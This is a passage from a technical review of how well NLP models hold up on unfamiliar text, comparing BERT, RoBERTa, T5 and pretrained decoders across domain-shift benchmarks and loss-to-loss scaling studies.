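BERT's smaller gap was mostly what its SQuAD score would have predicted. On the raw scores, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.2 extra points on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon, so a system on the trend line would have a smaller gap the higher its SQuAD score. With both axes rescaled by the probit, the slopes were 0.84 and 0.95, and each line accounted for 94% of the variation. Systems from before and after BERT broadly shared these lines, and BERT's effective robustness was small.

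Even when the overall fit is tight, individual scores can differ by several points. Of three entries that scored 86.7 on SQuAD, the one that used BERT scored 71.8 on Amazon, between the other two at 66.6 and 72.0. A single comparison can't rule out a modest advantage for BERT.

Two systems clearly deviated from the trend. The standard XLNet entry fell 10.7 points on the New York Times, where similar systems lost about 2. The variant XLNet-123 did not show this drop, so the problem was probably specific to the standard submission rather than the architecture. Delphi scored well above the trend line on Reddit and Amazon. It was trained on five question-answering datasets besides SQuAD, but other systems with similarly broad training showed little or no improvement in robustness.

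These results do not contradict the ones on movie reviews. BERT did much better on SST than older models with the same IMDb score, but stayed close to the common trend when the test data changed from Wikipedia to Amazon. The advantage from pretraining may depend on the task and on the older models in the comparison, and several of the SQuAD systems already used pretrained vectors or ELMo. *BloomNet* (2021), a smaller study on classifying the learning outcomes of courses, also shows no advantage. It reports a drop of about 20% for every pretrained transformer it tested, the same as for the other models.

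### Reversed labels instead of new text

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) seems to contradict the conclusion of Hendrycks's team. Mishra and colleagues reused ten of the same models and the same two movie-review datasets, but they changed the training labels and left the test reviews alone. They reversed between 30% and 90% of the labels, depending on the noise level, so that some positive reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. In the running example, this corresponds to a company whose Amazon reviews have the wrong star ratings, not to a move from reviews to tweets.

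With 30% of the labels reversed, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, BERT Base's from 91.4% to 80.4%, and that of averaged word2vec vectors from 80.8% to 80.5%. Mishra and colleagues measure robustness by how many labels they can reverse for each point of accuracy lost, so the word2vec model ranked first. RoBERTa was still eight points more accurate, which makes it the better choice for a company with noisy labels.

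Their summary of the results is also inconsistent. They write that transformers had the highest accuracy at every noise level, but their averages by model type put LSTMs ahead at 30% noise (82.9% against 80.4%) and again at 70%. The transformer average given for 30% matches BERT Base's score exactly, but the three transformers' scores actually average 85.7%. A flexible model may plausibly learn wrong labels more readily than a simple one, which could matter in practice, but the study does not test the effect of changes to the text.

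### Transformer or pretraining?

Hendrycks and colleagues compared a word2vec LSTM with BERT, which has a different architecture and many more parameters. BERT's whole network was also pretrained, while the LSTM started with pretrained word vectors and learned everything else from the labelled data. BERT performed better, but the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explain the improvement.

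Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, came closer to separating these. A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. They trained two neural parsers on *Wall Street Journal* text, one with an LSTM encoder and one with a transformer-style encoder, and tested them on other kinds of text. Without pretraining, the LSTM parser lost 12.4 F1 points on web text and the transformer-style parser lost 11.1. With BERT added, the losses fell to 6.4 and 6.9. Changing the architecture had made little difference, and adding a pretrained model nearly halved the gap. (BERT also made the parsers larger, so this is not a perfectly clean test of pretraining either.)

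Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, pretrained convolutional models and transformers on the same web corpus with the same objective. One of their tests, COGS, requires a model to translate sentences into logical formulas. Its out-of-distribution portion contains combinations of words and structures that are absent from the training data. Both kinds of model scored 95% on the in-distribution portion. On the out-of-distribution portion, the transformer scored 77.5% and the convolutional model 76.9%, so the transformer design brought almost no benefit on this test once pretraining was equal. COGS is a constructed test, so the result is weak evidence about performance on tweets.

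*Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) compares ELMo, a pretrained LSTM, with DistilBERT. It kept the pretrained parameters fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. The relative drops on two tasks were about 10% and 18% for ELMo and about 8% and 15% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's lead was much smaller than BERT's lead over the word2vec LSTM on most of the harder shifts in the 2020 study. The two models were pretrained on different corpora, so even this small lead may not come from the architecture.

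Fried and colleagues found that pretraining generally did not reduce error by a larger proportion on OOD text than on ID text. BERT removed 50% of the LSTM parser's error on the *Wall Street Journal* and 49% on web text, so the ratio of web error to *Journal* error stayed at about 2.5 while the absolute gap nearly halved. The reduction was only 38% on biomedical abstracts. Fried and colleagues suggest this may be because the abstracts are less like the books and Wikipedia text BERT was pretrained on.

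*Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) reports a different pattern for finding names of people, places and organisations. In that task, language-model pretraining helped most on the genres furthest from the news text used for training. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Measured in points, BERT also helped the LSTM parser more on unfamiliar text, adding 10.2 points on web text and 4.2 on the *Wall Street Journal*.

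## Fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same shifts

In the 2020 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, BERT Large usually lost at least as many points on unfamiliar text as BERT Base. In three 2023 studies that covered more datasets and a wider range of sizes, larger fine-tuned models mostly lost fewer points than smaller ones. But the improvement was often less than two points, and there was almost none on the task with the largest gap.

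The company with the Amazon reviews is choosing between fine-tuning the small version of a model and the large one. The two versions share a design and usually a pretraining corpus, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of size.

### Seven tasks with every domain as source and target

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks with five or six domains each. For sentiment analysis, the domains are five categories of Amazon product reviews and a set of airline reviews. For question answering, they are topics within SQuAD's Wikipedia passages, such as history and technology. Within each task, every domain has the same amount of training data and, in the classification tasks, the same mix of labels, so a drop in performance can't come from moving to a domain with less data or more negative reviews.

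The study measured more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 12 fine-tuned models with between 60 million and 737 million parameters and nine prompted large language models. Because each domain served in turn as the training domain, the average drop is both the average source drop and the average target drop.

The cleanest comparison by size is between RoBERTa Base (125 million parameters) and RoBERTa Large (355 million). All scores in this table are F1.

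| Task | Base: in-domain | Base: cross-domain | Base: average drop | Large: in-domain | Large: cross-domain | Large: average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.13 | 91.67 | 3.46 | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 |
| Natural language inference | 85.76 | 83.13 | 2.63 | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 |
| Question answering | 74.01 | 73.15 | 0.86 | 82.01 | 81.72 | 0.29 |

RoBERTa Large lost fewer points than RoBERTa Base on all three tasks. In natural language inference, the gap nearly halved and the error ratio (again based on 100 minus F1) fell from 1.18 to 1.14. RoBERTa Large made fewer mistakes everywhere, but in sentiment analysis, moving to a new domain multiplied both models' mistakes by 1.7.

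Some domain pairs also had larger drops than the averages suggest. In sentiment analysis, the largest target drop for any pair was 19.2 points for RoBERTa Base and 19.8 for RoBERTa Large. The largest for DeBERTa Large, a later encoder only slightly bigger than RoBERTa Large, was 10.3 points, so model family mattered more here than size.

Calderon and colleagues found that a small change to the training had a similar effect. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base again but froze its token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each word or word piece. In sentiment analysis, this cut the average drop from 3.46 to 2.96 points, matching a model nearly three times the size, and the worst target drop from 19.2 to 13.0. It helped less in natural language inference, where it cut the average drop from 2.63 to 2.27 but slightly raised the worst drops.

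For the other tasks, the published tables give scores for the two largest fine-tuned models and the average drop across all the fine-tuned models. Removing the two large models from that average gives the average for the smaller ones. In the next table, the large models are RoBERTa Large and DeBERTa Large for the first four tasks, and T5 Large and BART Large (another encoder-decoder) for the last three, which involve generating text. The figures are averages, each rounded separately.

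| Task | Large models: in-domain | Large models: cross-domain | Large models: average drop | Smaller models: average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 96.0 | 93.4 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Natural language inference | 89.9 | 88.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 72.6 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| Question answering | 78.3 | 77.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Question generation | 76.8 | 76.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
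| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Title generation | 66.2 | 65.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that drops shrink as models get larger, mainly in classification, and most of the table fits that. Drops on the generation tasks change little with size, but they were small to begin with. The generation tasks use BERTScore, which measures how close a generated text is to a reference text using another model's vectors, so a one-point drop in BERTScore isn't comparable to a one-point drop in F1.

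Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the exception, and it has by far the largest gap. In this task a model has to identify the particular things a reviewer comments on, such as a laptop's battery, and judge the opinion of each. The large models, with roughly 400 million parameters, lost almost as much as the smaller ones, with roughly 100 million. One plausible reason is that a model trained on restaurant reviews has seen very few opinions about batteries. Each domain also had only about 2,000 training examples.

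Question answering results are also less consistent than the RoBERTa rows suggest. Across the four sizes of DeBERTa, from smallest to largest, the average drops were 1.06, 0.64, 0.19 and 0.44 points, and the largest version scored four points lower in-domain than the second largest. DistilBERT scored 18 points lower in-domain than RoBERTa Base but had a slightly smaller drop. When a change of topic lowers scores by less than a point, differences between model sizes are hard to distinguish from noise.

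In a harder version of the shift, the share of unanswerable questions varied between topics, from 5% to 40%. The average drop stayed below one point for every model, because moves to easier topics offset moves to harder ones. But RoBERTa Base's worst target drop rose from 5.0 to 24.4 points, while RoBERTa Large's rose from 2.5 to 10.6. Size seems to have helped RoBERTa with the new mix of questions, but it didn't help DeBERTa, whose largest version had a worst target drop of 15.8 points, compared with 10.0 for the next size down.

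More fine-tuning data raised scores both in-domain and across domains, but it did not reliably narrow the gap between them. In classification, the worst drops shrank and the average drop barely changed. In summarisation and title generation, the drops grew. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to "source domain anchoring", in which more examples tie a model more closely to the domain they come from.

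The prompted models, which had only four solved examples from a source domain, usually lost fewer points than the fine-tuned models when the source and test domains differed. The team tested them on three domains per task. In sentiment analysis, GPT-4 scored 95.2 when the examples matched the test domain and 94.7 when they didn't, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, GPT-4 fell from 51.0 to 47.9 and the fine-tuned model from 74.4 to 47.2. The fine-tuned model lost about nine times as many points there, but its final score was still close to GPT-4's.

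A small drop does not mean that a model performs well. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters lost only 0.3 points in natural language inference, but it started at 56.6, while the fine-tuned model scored 89.0 across domains. Larger prompted models also did not reliably have smaller drops. Orca 2, a version of Llama 2 trained further with GPT-4's help, scored higher on every task with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Its average drop was smaller in sentiment analysis and question answering but larger in natural language inference and aspect-based sentiment analysis. Each domain had only 200 test examples, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

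### Why the slope decides whether the gap narrows

Suppose that OOD scores rise with ID scores along a straight line:

OOD = a + b × ID

The absolute gap is then

ID − OOD = (1 − b) × ID − a

Each extra point of ID score changes the gap by 1 − b points. If the slope b is 0.6 and the intercept a is 2, a model that scores 80 on reviews scores 50 on tweets, and one that scores 90 on reviews scores 56 on tweets. The better model scores six points higher on tweets, but its gap is 34 points rather than 30. If the slope were above one, the better model would have the smaller gap.

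RoBERTa's gap narrowed from Base to Large because its gains were larger across domains than in-domain. In natural language inference, it gained 3.5 points in-domain and 4.7 across domains, a slope of about 1.3. The slope was about 1.8 in sentiment analysis and 1.07 in question answering. The SQuAD systems in the 2020 study by Miller, Krauth and colleagues also had slopes above one.

Yuan and colleagues report mostly the opposite for BOSS. Its shifts are harder than those in the benchmark above, partly because the team favoured candidate datasets on which a model trained on the ID dataset did worst. Sentiment analysis goes from Amazon reviews to tweets, SST movie reviews and DynaSent, a set of deliberately difficult sentences. Natural language inference goes from MNLI to legal contracts, sentence pairs written by GPT-3, and ANLI, which people wrote to fool existing models. Named entity recognition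 goes from Wikipedia to news, legal text and social media. Question answering goes from SQuAD to news stories (NewsQA), quiz questions with search results (SearchQA) and adversarial questions. Toxicity detection goes from online comments to tweets, GPT-3-written text and altered comments.

To get models with a wide range of ID scores, the team used three sizes of T5 (or DeBERTa, for named entity recognition) and varied the number of training steps, training examples and tuned parameters. They then plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score.

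The most common result, seen in sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity tests, was a straight line with a slope below one. The line was closest to the diagonal for news and furthest from it for social media. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models with higher ID scores lose more performance under a shift.

In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly with ID scores at first, then much faster once the ID score passed a certain point. The change was sharpest for SearchQA. The team suggests that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and pick up the general skill later.

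In natural language inference, OOD scores followed a V-shaped curve, falling and then rising as ID scores increased. The proposed explanation, which was not tested, is that a model of middling ability gets better at a distracting task, such as checking whether two sentences share words, while a more capable model learns to ignore it. In one toxicity test, on comments altered to evade a classifier, OOD scores only fell as ID scores rose.

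These curves are weaker evidence about model size than they seem, because they include models that have barely begun to learn the task. A model that has learned nothing about finding names scores about 0 on every dataset and so has no gap. A fully trained DeBERTa scored 79.9 on Wikipedia text and 45.5 on social media. If social media scores are plotted against Wikipedia scores, a straight line from the untrained model to DeBERTa has a slope of about 0.6, and the slope would be below one for any model that ends up worse on unfamiliar text. Much of the widening of the gap therefore comes from learning the task at all.

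The V shapes call for similar caution. On ANLI, all the plotted scores lie between about 28% and 38%, and random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the models on both arms of that V had hardly learned to do the test. The team also removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines.

In the sentiment plots, T5 Small followed a flatter line than T5 Base and T5 Large, so the bigger models gained more OOD accuracy for each extra point of ID accuracy on Amazon reviews. But the bigger models also had higher ID accuracy, so the plots would look much the same if all three sizes followed a single curve that steepens as ID accuracy rises.

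### Two fully trained T5 models

A more direct test is to compare models that have finished training. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, with about three billion parameters, on the full ID datasets, and they give scores for a smaller T5 trained on the same data. (Their descriptions of the smaller model vary, but it appears to be T5 Large, which is about a quarter of the size.)

| Shift | Smaller T5: ID | Smaller T5: OOD | T5-3B: ID | T5-3B: OOD | Change in gap |
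|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to tweets | 90.9 | 49.9 | 90.6 | 50.9 | −1.3 |
| Amazon to SST | 90.9 | 75.2 | 90.6 | 74.1 | +0.7 |
| Amazon to DynaSent | 90.9 | 47.4 | 90.6 | 51.1 | −4.0 |
| MNLI to contracts | 89.4 | 37.1 | 90.6 | 44.6 | −6.3 |
| MNLI to GPT-3-written pairs | 89.4 | 63.3 | 90.6 | 65.2 | −0.6 |
| MNLI to ANLI | 89.4 | 36.2 | 90.6 | 46.0 | −8.5 |
| SQuAD to NewsQA | 93.1 | 63.8 | 94.4 | 66.4 | −1.4 |
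| SQuAD to SearchQA | 93.1 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 34.8 | +4.0 |
| SQuAD to adversarial questions | 93.1 | 51.2 | 94.4 | 57.5 | −5.0 |

The gap narrowed on seven of the nine shifts, although the curves had suggested that better models lose more. But three of the four largest improvements were on datasets built to defeat earlier models. Of the five natural shifts (tweets, SST, contracts, NewsQA and SearchQA), the gap narrowed on three and widened on two.

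The team's choice of datasets probably makes the larger model look better than it is. They picked tests on which a T5 model about the size of the smaller one did badly. Some of those failures would have been specific to that T5, so almost any other model would probably do a little better on the tests.

The first row shows the running example with real models. Making T5 about four times bigger raised its accuracy on tweets by one point, from 49.9% to 50.9%, which is still 40 points below its accuracy on reviews. A one-point difference may just be variation between training runs.

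### Which older tests still cause trouble

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested a much wider range of sizes. They went through 177 NLP papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 commonly used pairs of training and test sets, which they call splits. They fine-tuned 19 models on these splits. The models came from five families and ranged from a T5 with 60 million parameters to OPT-13B, a decoder with 13 billion.

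They counted an OOD split as solved if at least one model scored over 90% on the ID test and lost no more than three points on the OOD test. Fourteen splits qualified. They advise against using these splits for further research on fine-tuned models, since it is hard to show that a method improves robustness where ordinary fine-tuning loses almost nothing.

In most of the 14, a small model met the standard, so they are better evidence that the tests were easy than that scale had closed the gap. The standard is also lenient, because only one of the 19 models has to meet it. Even so, most of the 101 splits did not pass. Models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI, a similar dataset based on photo captions, but poorly on sentence pairs from dialogue. Nearly all the splits for claim verification (checking a statement against evidence) and recognising paraphrases remained difficult.

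No reading-comprehension model that scored above 90 F1 on ID data kept a similar score on OOD data. Among models with at least 85 F1 on ID data, the best reached 66.6 on NewsQA, about 25 points below its ID score. T5-3B had scored 66.4 on NewsQA in the BOSS experiments, so including models several times larger did not visibly improve the best score.

Results were mixed on challenge sets, which researchers build to expose a particular weakness. The best sentiment classifiers scored almost as well on theirs as on ordinary data. The best paraphrase model scored about 93% on ordinary pairs of questions but 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, where the two questions share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning. "Can a dog catch a cold from a child?" and "Can a child catch a cold from a dog?" would be such a pair. On the three rounds of ANLI, the best scores were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.

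In one case, better training data helped where size had not. HANS tests whether models assume that one sentence follows from another because they share words. The best models trained on the usual inference datasets scored 98.9% on one part of HANS but only about 70% on the other two. Gupta and colleagues then trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, the GPT-3-written sentence pairs that BOSS uses as a test. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI but did well on all three parts of HANS.

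CheckList is a collection of simple tests of basic skills, such as recognising that a negation changes a question's meaning. All 19 models scored over 89% on the standard test for duplicate questions, yet the weakest scored 51% on CheckList. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next larger one. On seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60%. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the largest T5.

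Constructed tests can also exaggerate a model's weakness. TextFooler, an automatic attack that swaps words until a model changes its answer, succeeded by the usual count on 94.9% of the MNLI examples that GPT-2 XL had classified correctly. When Gupta and colleagues excluded swaps that changed the correct answer or were caught by a separate detector, the success rate fell to 6%. That figure is too low, because they had trained the detector on TextFooler's output, but the usual count was clearly too high.

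### Why the 2020 comparison found no benefit from size

BERT Large is about three times the size of BERT Base, while the largest T5 model in the later studies is almost 200 times the size of the smallest. A wider range makes a small trend easier to see, but it can't fully explain the difference in results. RoBERTa Large is also only about three times the size of RoBERTa Base, yet its gap in natural language inference was much smaller than the Base model's.

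The number of shifts probably also mattered. Calderon and colleagues averaged over 20 or 30 domain shifts per task, in both directions, while many of the 2020 results came from a single shift. In the later study's natural language inference results, the difference between the two domains' in-domain scores accounted for 83% of the variation in source drops but only 6% of the variation in target drops, so a few source drops could easily hide a one-point improvement.

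Several of the 2020 tests were also too easy. On restaurant reviews from different cuisines, both BERT models lost less than a point, which left the larger one almost no room to improve. The shift between the movie-review datasets SST and IMDb is similarly easy. On the BOSS scale, SST is nearly twice as similar to IMDb as to any of the other five sentiment datasets. A T5 trained on Amazon reviews scored higher on IMDb (92.7%) than on Amazon (90.9%), although IMDb is easier because it has two labels instead of three. Yuan and colleagues left out the four question-answering test sets from 2020 because a T5 trained on SQuAD lost only about four points on them.

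The choice of measure explains some of the remaining disagreement. Awadalla and colleagues found almost no correlation between model size and effective robustness in question answering. This is compatible with the shrinking gaps reported here, because a larger model can lose fewer points out of distribution and still perform only as well as its in-distribution score predicts. RoBERTa's unchanged error ratio in sentiment analysis also suggests that a smaller gap need not mean greater robustness. Natural language inference is the best candidate for a real gain, since RoBERTa's gap there shrank on every measure that can be computed from two models.

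All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The largest that any of the three teams fine-tuned had 13 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the gap keeps shrinking in much larger fine-tuned models. Gupta and colleagues note that fully fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model was already close to the limit of what many organisations could afford.

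## Prediction loss on unfamiliar text as pretraining is scaled up

In the fine-tuning studies, researchers used pretrained models that other people had released, so they could not control what text each model had seen. A cleaner way to study scale is to pretrain a series of models on one known corpus, vary only their size or the length of their training, and test each on text from other sources. Researchers who do this usually measure how well a model predicts the text, because small pretrained models are often no better than chance at answering questions about it.

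### Loss and perplexity

A decoder gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If every p were 5%, the loss would be about 3.0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

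No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because nobody can predict every word that someone else will write. The lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited size and data is called the irreducible loss. It varies between kinds of text, so a model can have a higher loss on tweets than on encyclopedia articles simply because tweets are harder to predict.

### A roughly constant offset

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained decoders with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It measured the models' loss on held-out WebText2 pages and on text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a broad crawl of the web) and two collections of books.

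As the models grew, their loss on the other sources fell in parallel with their loss on WebText2. Kaplan and colleagues describe the gap between these losses as "a roughly constant offset" in their summary and as "very slowly growing" in the caption of the plot. They also report that loss on every source followed a power law in model size with nearly the same exponent. With identical exponents, each doubling of model size would cut every loss, and therefore the offset, by about 5%. All three descriptions can be roughly true over the tested range, but they would lead to different forecasts for a model a thousand times larger.

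The loss on other sources depended almost entirely on the loss on WebText2. A large model partway through training did about as well on the other sources as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the number of layers made no visible difference. (One 12-layer model did overfit on a book collection, which surprised the team and did not happen in their other experiments.)

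As with accuracy, whether a constant offset counts as a constant gap depends on the measure. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages like its training data and 3.5 on tweets, and a large model has losses of 2.5 and 3.0. The offset is 0.5 for both models.

| Measure | Small model (3.0 and 3.5) | Large model (2.5 and 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexities | 20.1 and 33.1 | 12.2 and 20.1 |
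| Perplexity difference | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| Perplexity ratio | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Loss difference / web-page loss | 17% | 20% |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 5.0% and 3.0% | 8.2% and 5.0% |

The perplexity difference shrinks by more than a third, while the relative loss gap grows. The gap in typical probability, which is a geometric mean, grows from 2.0 to 3.2 points. The perplexity ratio stays the same because loss is the logarithm of perplexity and the difference in loss is constant. The relative loss gap is the least informative of these measures because it is calculated as if the best possible loss were zero.

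The large model predicts tweets, which are unfamiliar text, as well as the small model predicts web pages. Loss on familiar text has fallen by the same amount, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text has not narrowed.

### Loss-to-loss scaling laws

A constant offset is one case of a more general pattern. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, pretrained 88 models on each of six datasets, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the datasets were web text, one was mostly mathematical and one was entirely computer code. The team then looked for a formula that predicts a model's loss on one source from its loss on another, and found that a shifted power law fits well:

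L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

L_train is the model's loss on its pretraining source, and L_test is its loss on a different source. E_train and E_test are the irreducible losses on those two sources for a model pretrained on the first. The formula relates L_train − E_train to L_test − E_test, the amounts by which the model could still improve on each source. K scales one amount to the other, and κ (kappa) sets how the ratio between them changes as the model improves.

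The researchers first fit an ordinary scaling law to each loss, which predicts it from the number of parameters and training tokens. The losses these laws predict for infinitely many parameters and tokens are the irreducible losses, E_train and E_test. The researchers then fit K and κ to the pairs of losses. After subtracting the irreducible losses, the points should fall on a straight line with slope κ on logarithmic axes.

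When K and κ are both 1, the formula reduces to L_test = L_train + (E_test − E_train), so the two losses differ by a constant. When κ is above 1, equal reductions in training loss bring smaller and smaller reductions in test loss, and when κ is below 1, they bring larger and larger ones. The gap narrows wherever test loss is falling faster than training loss.

The published fits for models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, include examples of two of these patterns. HellaSwag asks a model to pick a sensible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. The loss on each is the loss on the text of the correct answer. Putting three training losses into the fitted formulas gives these values:

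| FineWeb-Edu loss | HellaSwag loss (K = 0.93, κ = 1.08) | Gap | ARC-Easy loss (K = 4.68, κ = 0.36) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.59 | 0.09 | 5.52 | 2.02 |
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 0.08 | 4.80 | 1.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.59 | 0.09 | 3.79 | 1.29 |

The gap barely changes on HellaSwag, but on ARC-Easy it shrinks, and does so faster as the models improve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that science questions may resemble rare parts of the pretraining data, which models learn only when they are larger or trained for longer.

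Most of the curves relating loss on one body of text to loss on another were close to straight. The clearest exceptions were models pretrained on English and tested on code. Their loss on code levelled off while their loss on English was still falling, so reducing their loss on English further would have helped little with code.

The irreducible losses matter as much as the shape of the curve. The fitted irreducible loss on HellaSwag was 2.08 for models pretrained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, and 2.48 for models pretrained on code. If those estimates are right, scaling up a code model would never bring its loss closer than 0.4 to the FineWeb limit. This gap resembles the target drop.

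The fits predicted the losses of six 3.3-billion-parameter models, which used about 20 times as much computation as the largest models in the fits. But the loss floors are extrapolated to infinite scale, and the team thinks errors in estimating them are the most likely reason for the fits to fail.

### Changing one factor at a time

Brandfonbrener's team used one architecture and one training recipe, so their curves could have been specific to that setup. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Their method is similar to that of the image-model work on accuracy on the line, which their title refers to.

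The team trained models with two very different architectures. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and carries forward a compressed summary of it. Each came in nine sizes, up to about 420 million parameters. The pretraining corpora were FineWeb-Edu, C4 (a cleaned web crawl) and the Pile (a mixture of many sources) with its copyrighted material removed. The team also included public models of up to 20 billion parameters. They measured loss on five general corpora and on the correct answers to nine sets of multiple-choice questions.

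The baseline was Llama pretrained on FineWeb-Edu. For each setup, the researchers plotted the checkpoints' losses on FineWeb-Edu against their losses on other datasets and fitted the shifted power law. They then changed one factor, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the original curve. They could not train every combination of pretraining data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so to test each of these factors they compared models that matched on the other two.

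Different tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths, so losses per token are hard to compare. The team therefore converted losses to bits per byte of text when comparing set-ups. To measure how far each change moved the curve, they calculated the area between the old and new curves over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

| Factor changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.22 |
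| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

An area of 0.22 over that range is an average distance of 0.11 bits per byte, about ten times the distance for any other factor. The range goes down to zero, which no model can reach, so the figures are more useful for ranking the factors than for estimating what a user would notice.

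The team also published the losses of individual models after about eight billion tokens of training. The models in the next table have about 420 million parameters. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects.

| Model | Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu loss | Pile loss | ARC-Easy loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
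| Llama | Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| Mamba | Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 6.25 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 6.34 | 5.04 |

On MMLU, changing Llama's pretraining corpus from C4 to FineWeb-Edu more than halved the loss, while changing the architecture moved it by at most 0.3. Architecture had a larger effect on ARC-Easy. When both models were pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama and Mamba had the same loss on the training source, but Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower. Some corpus changes had about as large an effect on that test.

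Increasing model size lowered the loss on both datasets by similar amounts, as Kaplan's team would have predicted. A Llama model with 365 million parameters had losses of 2.98 on FineWeb-Edu and 3.98 on the Pile. A slightly larger one had losses of 2.90 and 3.89, so the gap went from 1.00 to 0.99.

One group of public models clearly did not follow the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models. The team suspects weight tying, in which a model uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, but did not test this. The team also dropped the runs with Adam, a common optimizer, because most of them failed to converge, so the finding on optimizer settings covers only ordinary settings that worked.

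### Along the curve or onto another one

In these experiments, increasing model size alone did not improve effective robustness, because larger models stayed on the same curve. Changing the pretraining data moved a model onto a different curve.

Scaling up can still narrow the gap. Where the curve is steep, as it is for ARC-Easy, a larger model closes some of the gap just by moving further along the curve. The result also does not contradict the larger RoBERTa's smaller drops, which were measured differently, after fine-tuning.

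Pretraining Llama on the Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu cut its loss on the Pile from 3.89 to 2.75, but only because the Pile was no longer unfamiliar. The same change raised its loss on FineWeb-Edu from 2.90 to 3.32. A company that wants a model to handle tweets would probably do better with a corpus that contains tweets than with a larger model trained without them, but this makes tweets familiar and doesn't show how the model would do on other unfamiliar sources.

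A developer who releases a larger model has usually changed the pretraining data too, so a smaller gap in the new model could come from its size or its data. The controlled comparisons of size stop at about 420 million parameters. The larger public models fit the pattern, but they differ in more than size.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at a finer scale in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained GPT-style models of up to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and compared their losses on thousands of small batches of text. After about 2,000 training steps, switching optimizers changed the loss by nearly the same amount on every batch. Moderate changes to the architecture also had a uniform effect, but pretraining on a different source could change which tokens were relatively easy. A change that lowers the loss equally on every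 token cannot alter the gap between two bodies of text. Their main tests used held-out text from the training source, but they report that the pattern also holds under moderate distribution shifts.

The choice of optimizer may still matter when researchers combine models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes blends of two models pretrained on Wikipedia text, one with the optimizer AdamW and one with Muon. The blends' losses stayed close to the weighted average of the two models' losses on Wikipedia text and were lower than that average on a separate collection of stories. But a blend can beat the average without beating the better of the two models, so this is at most a small exception.

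### From loss to task accuracy

A model with a lower loss on tweets predicts their words better, but it may be no better at telling whether the writer is happy, since most words in a tweet have little to do with the writer's mood.

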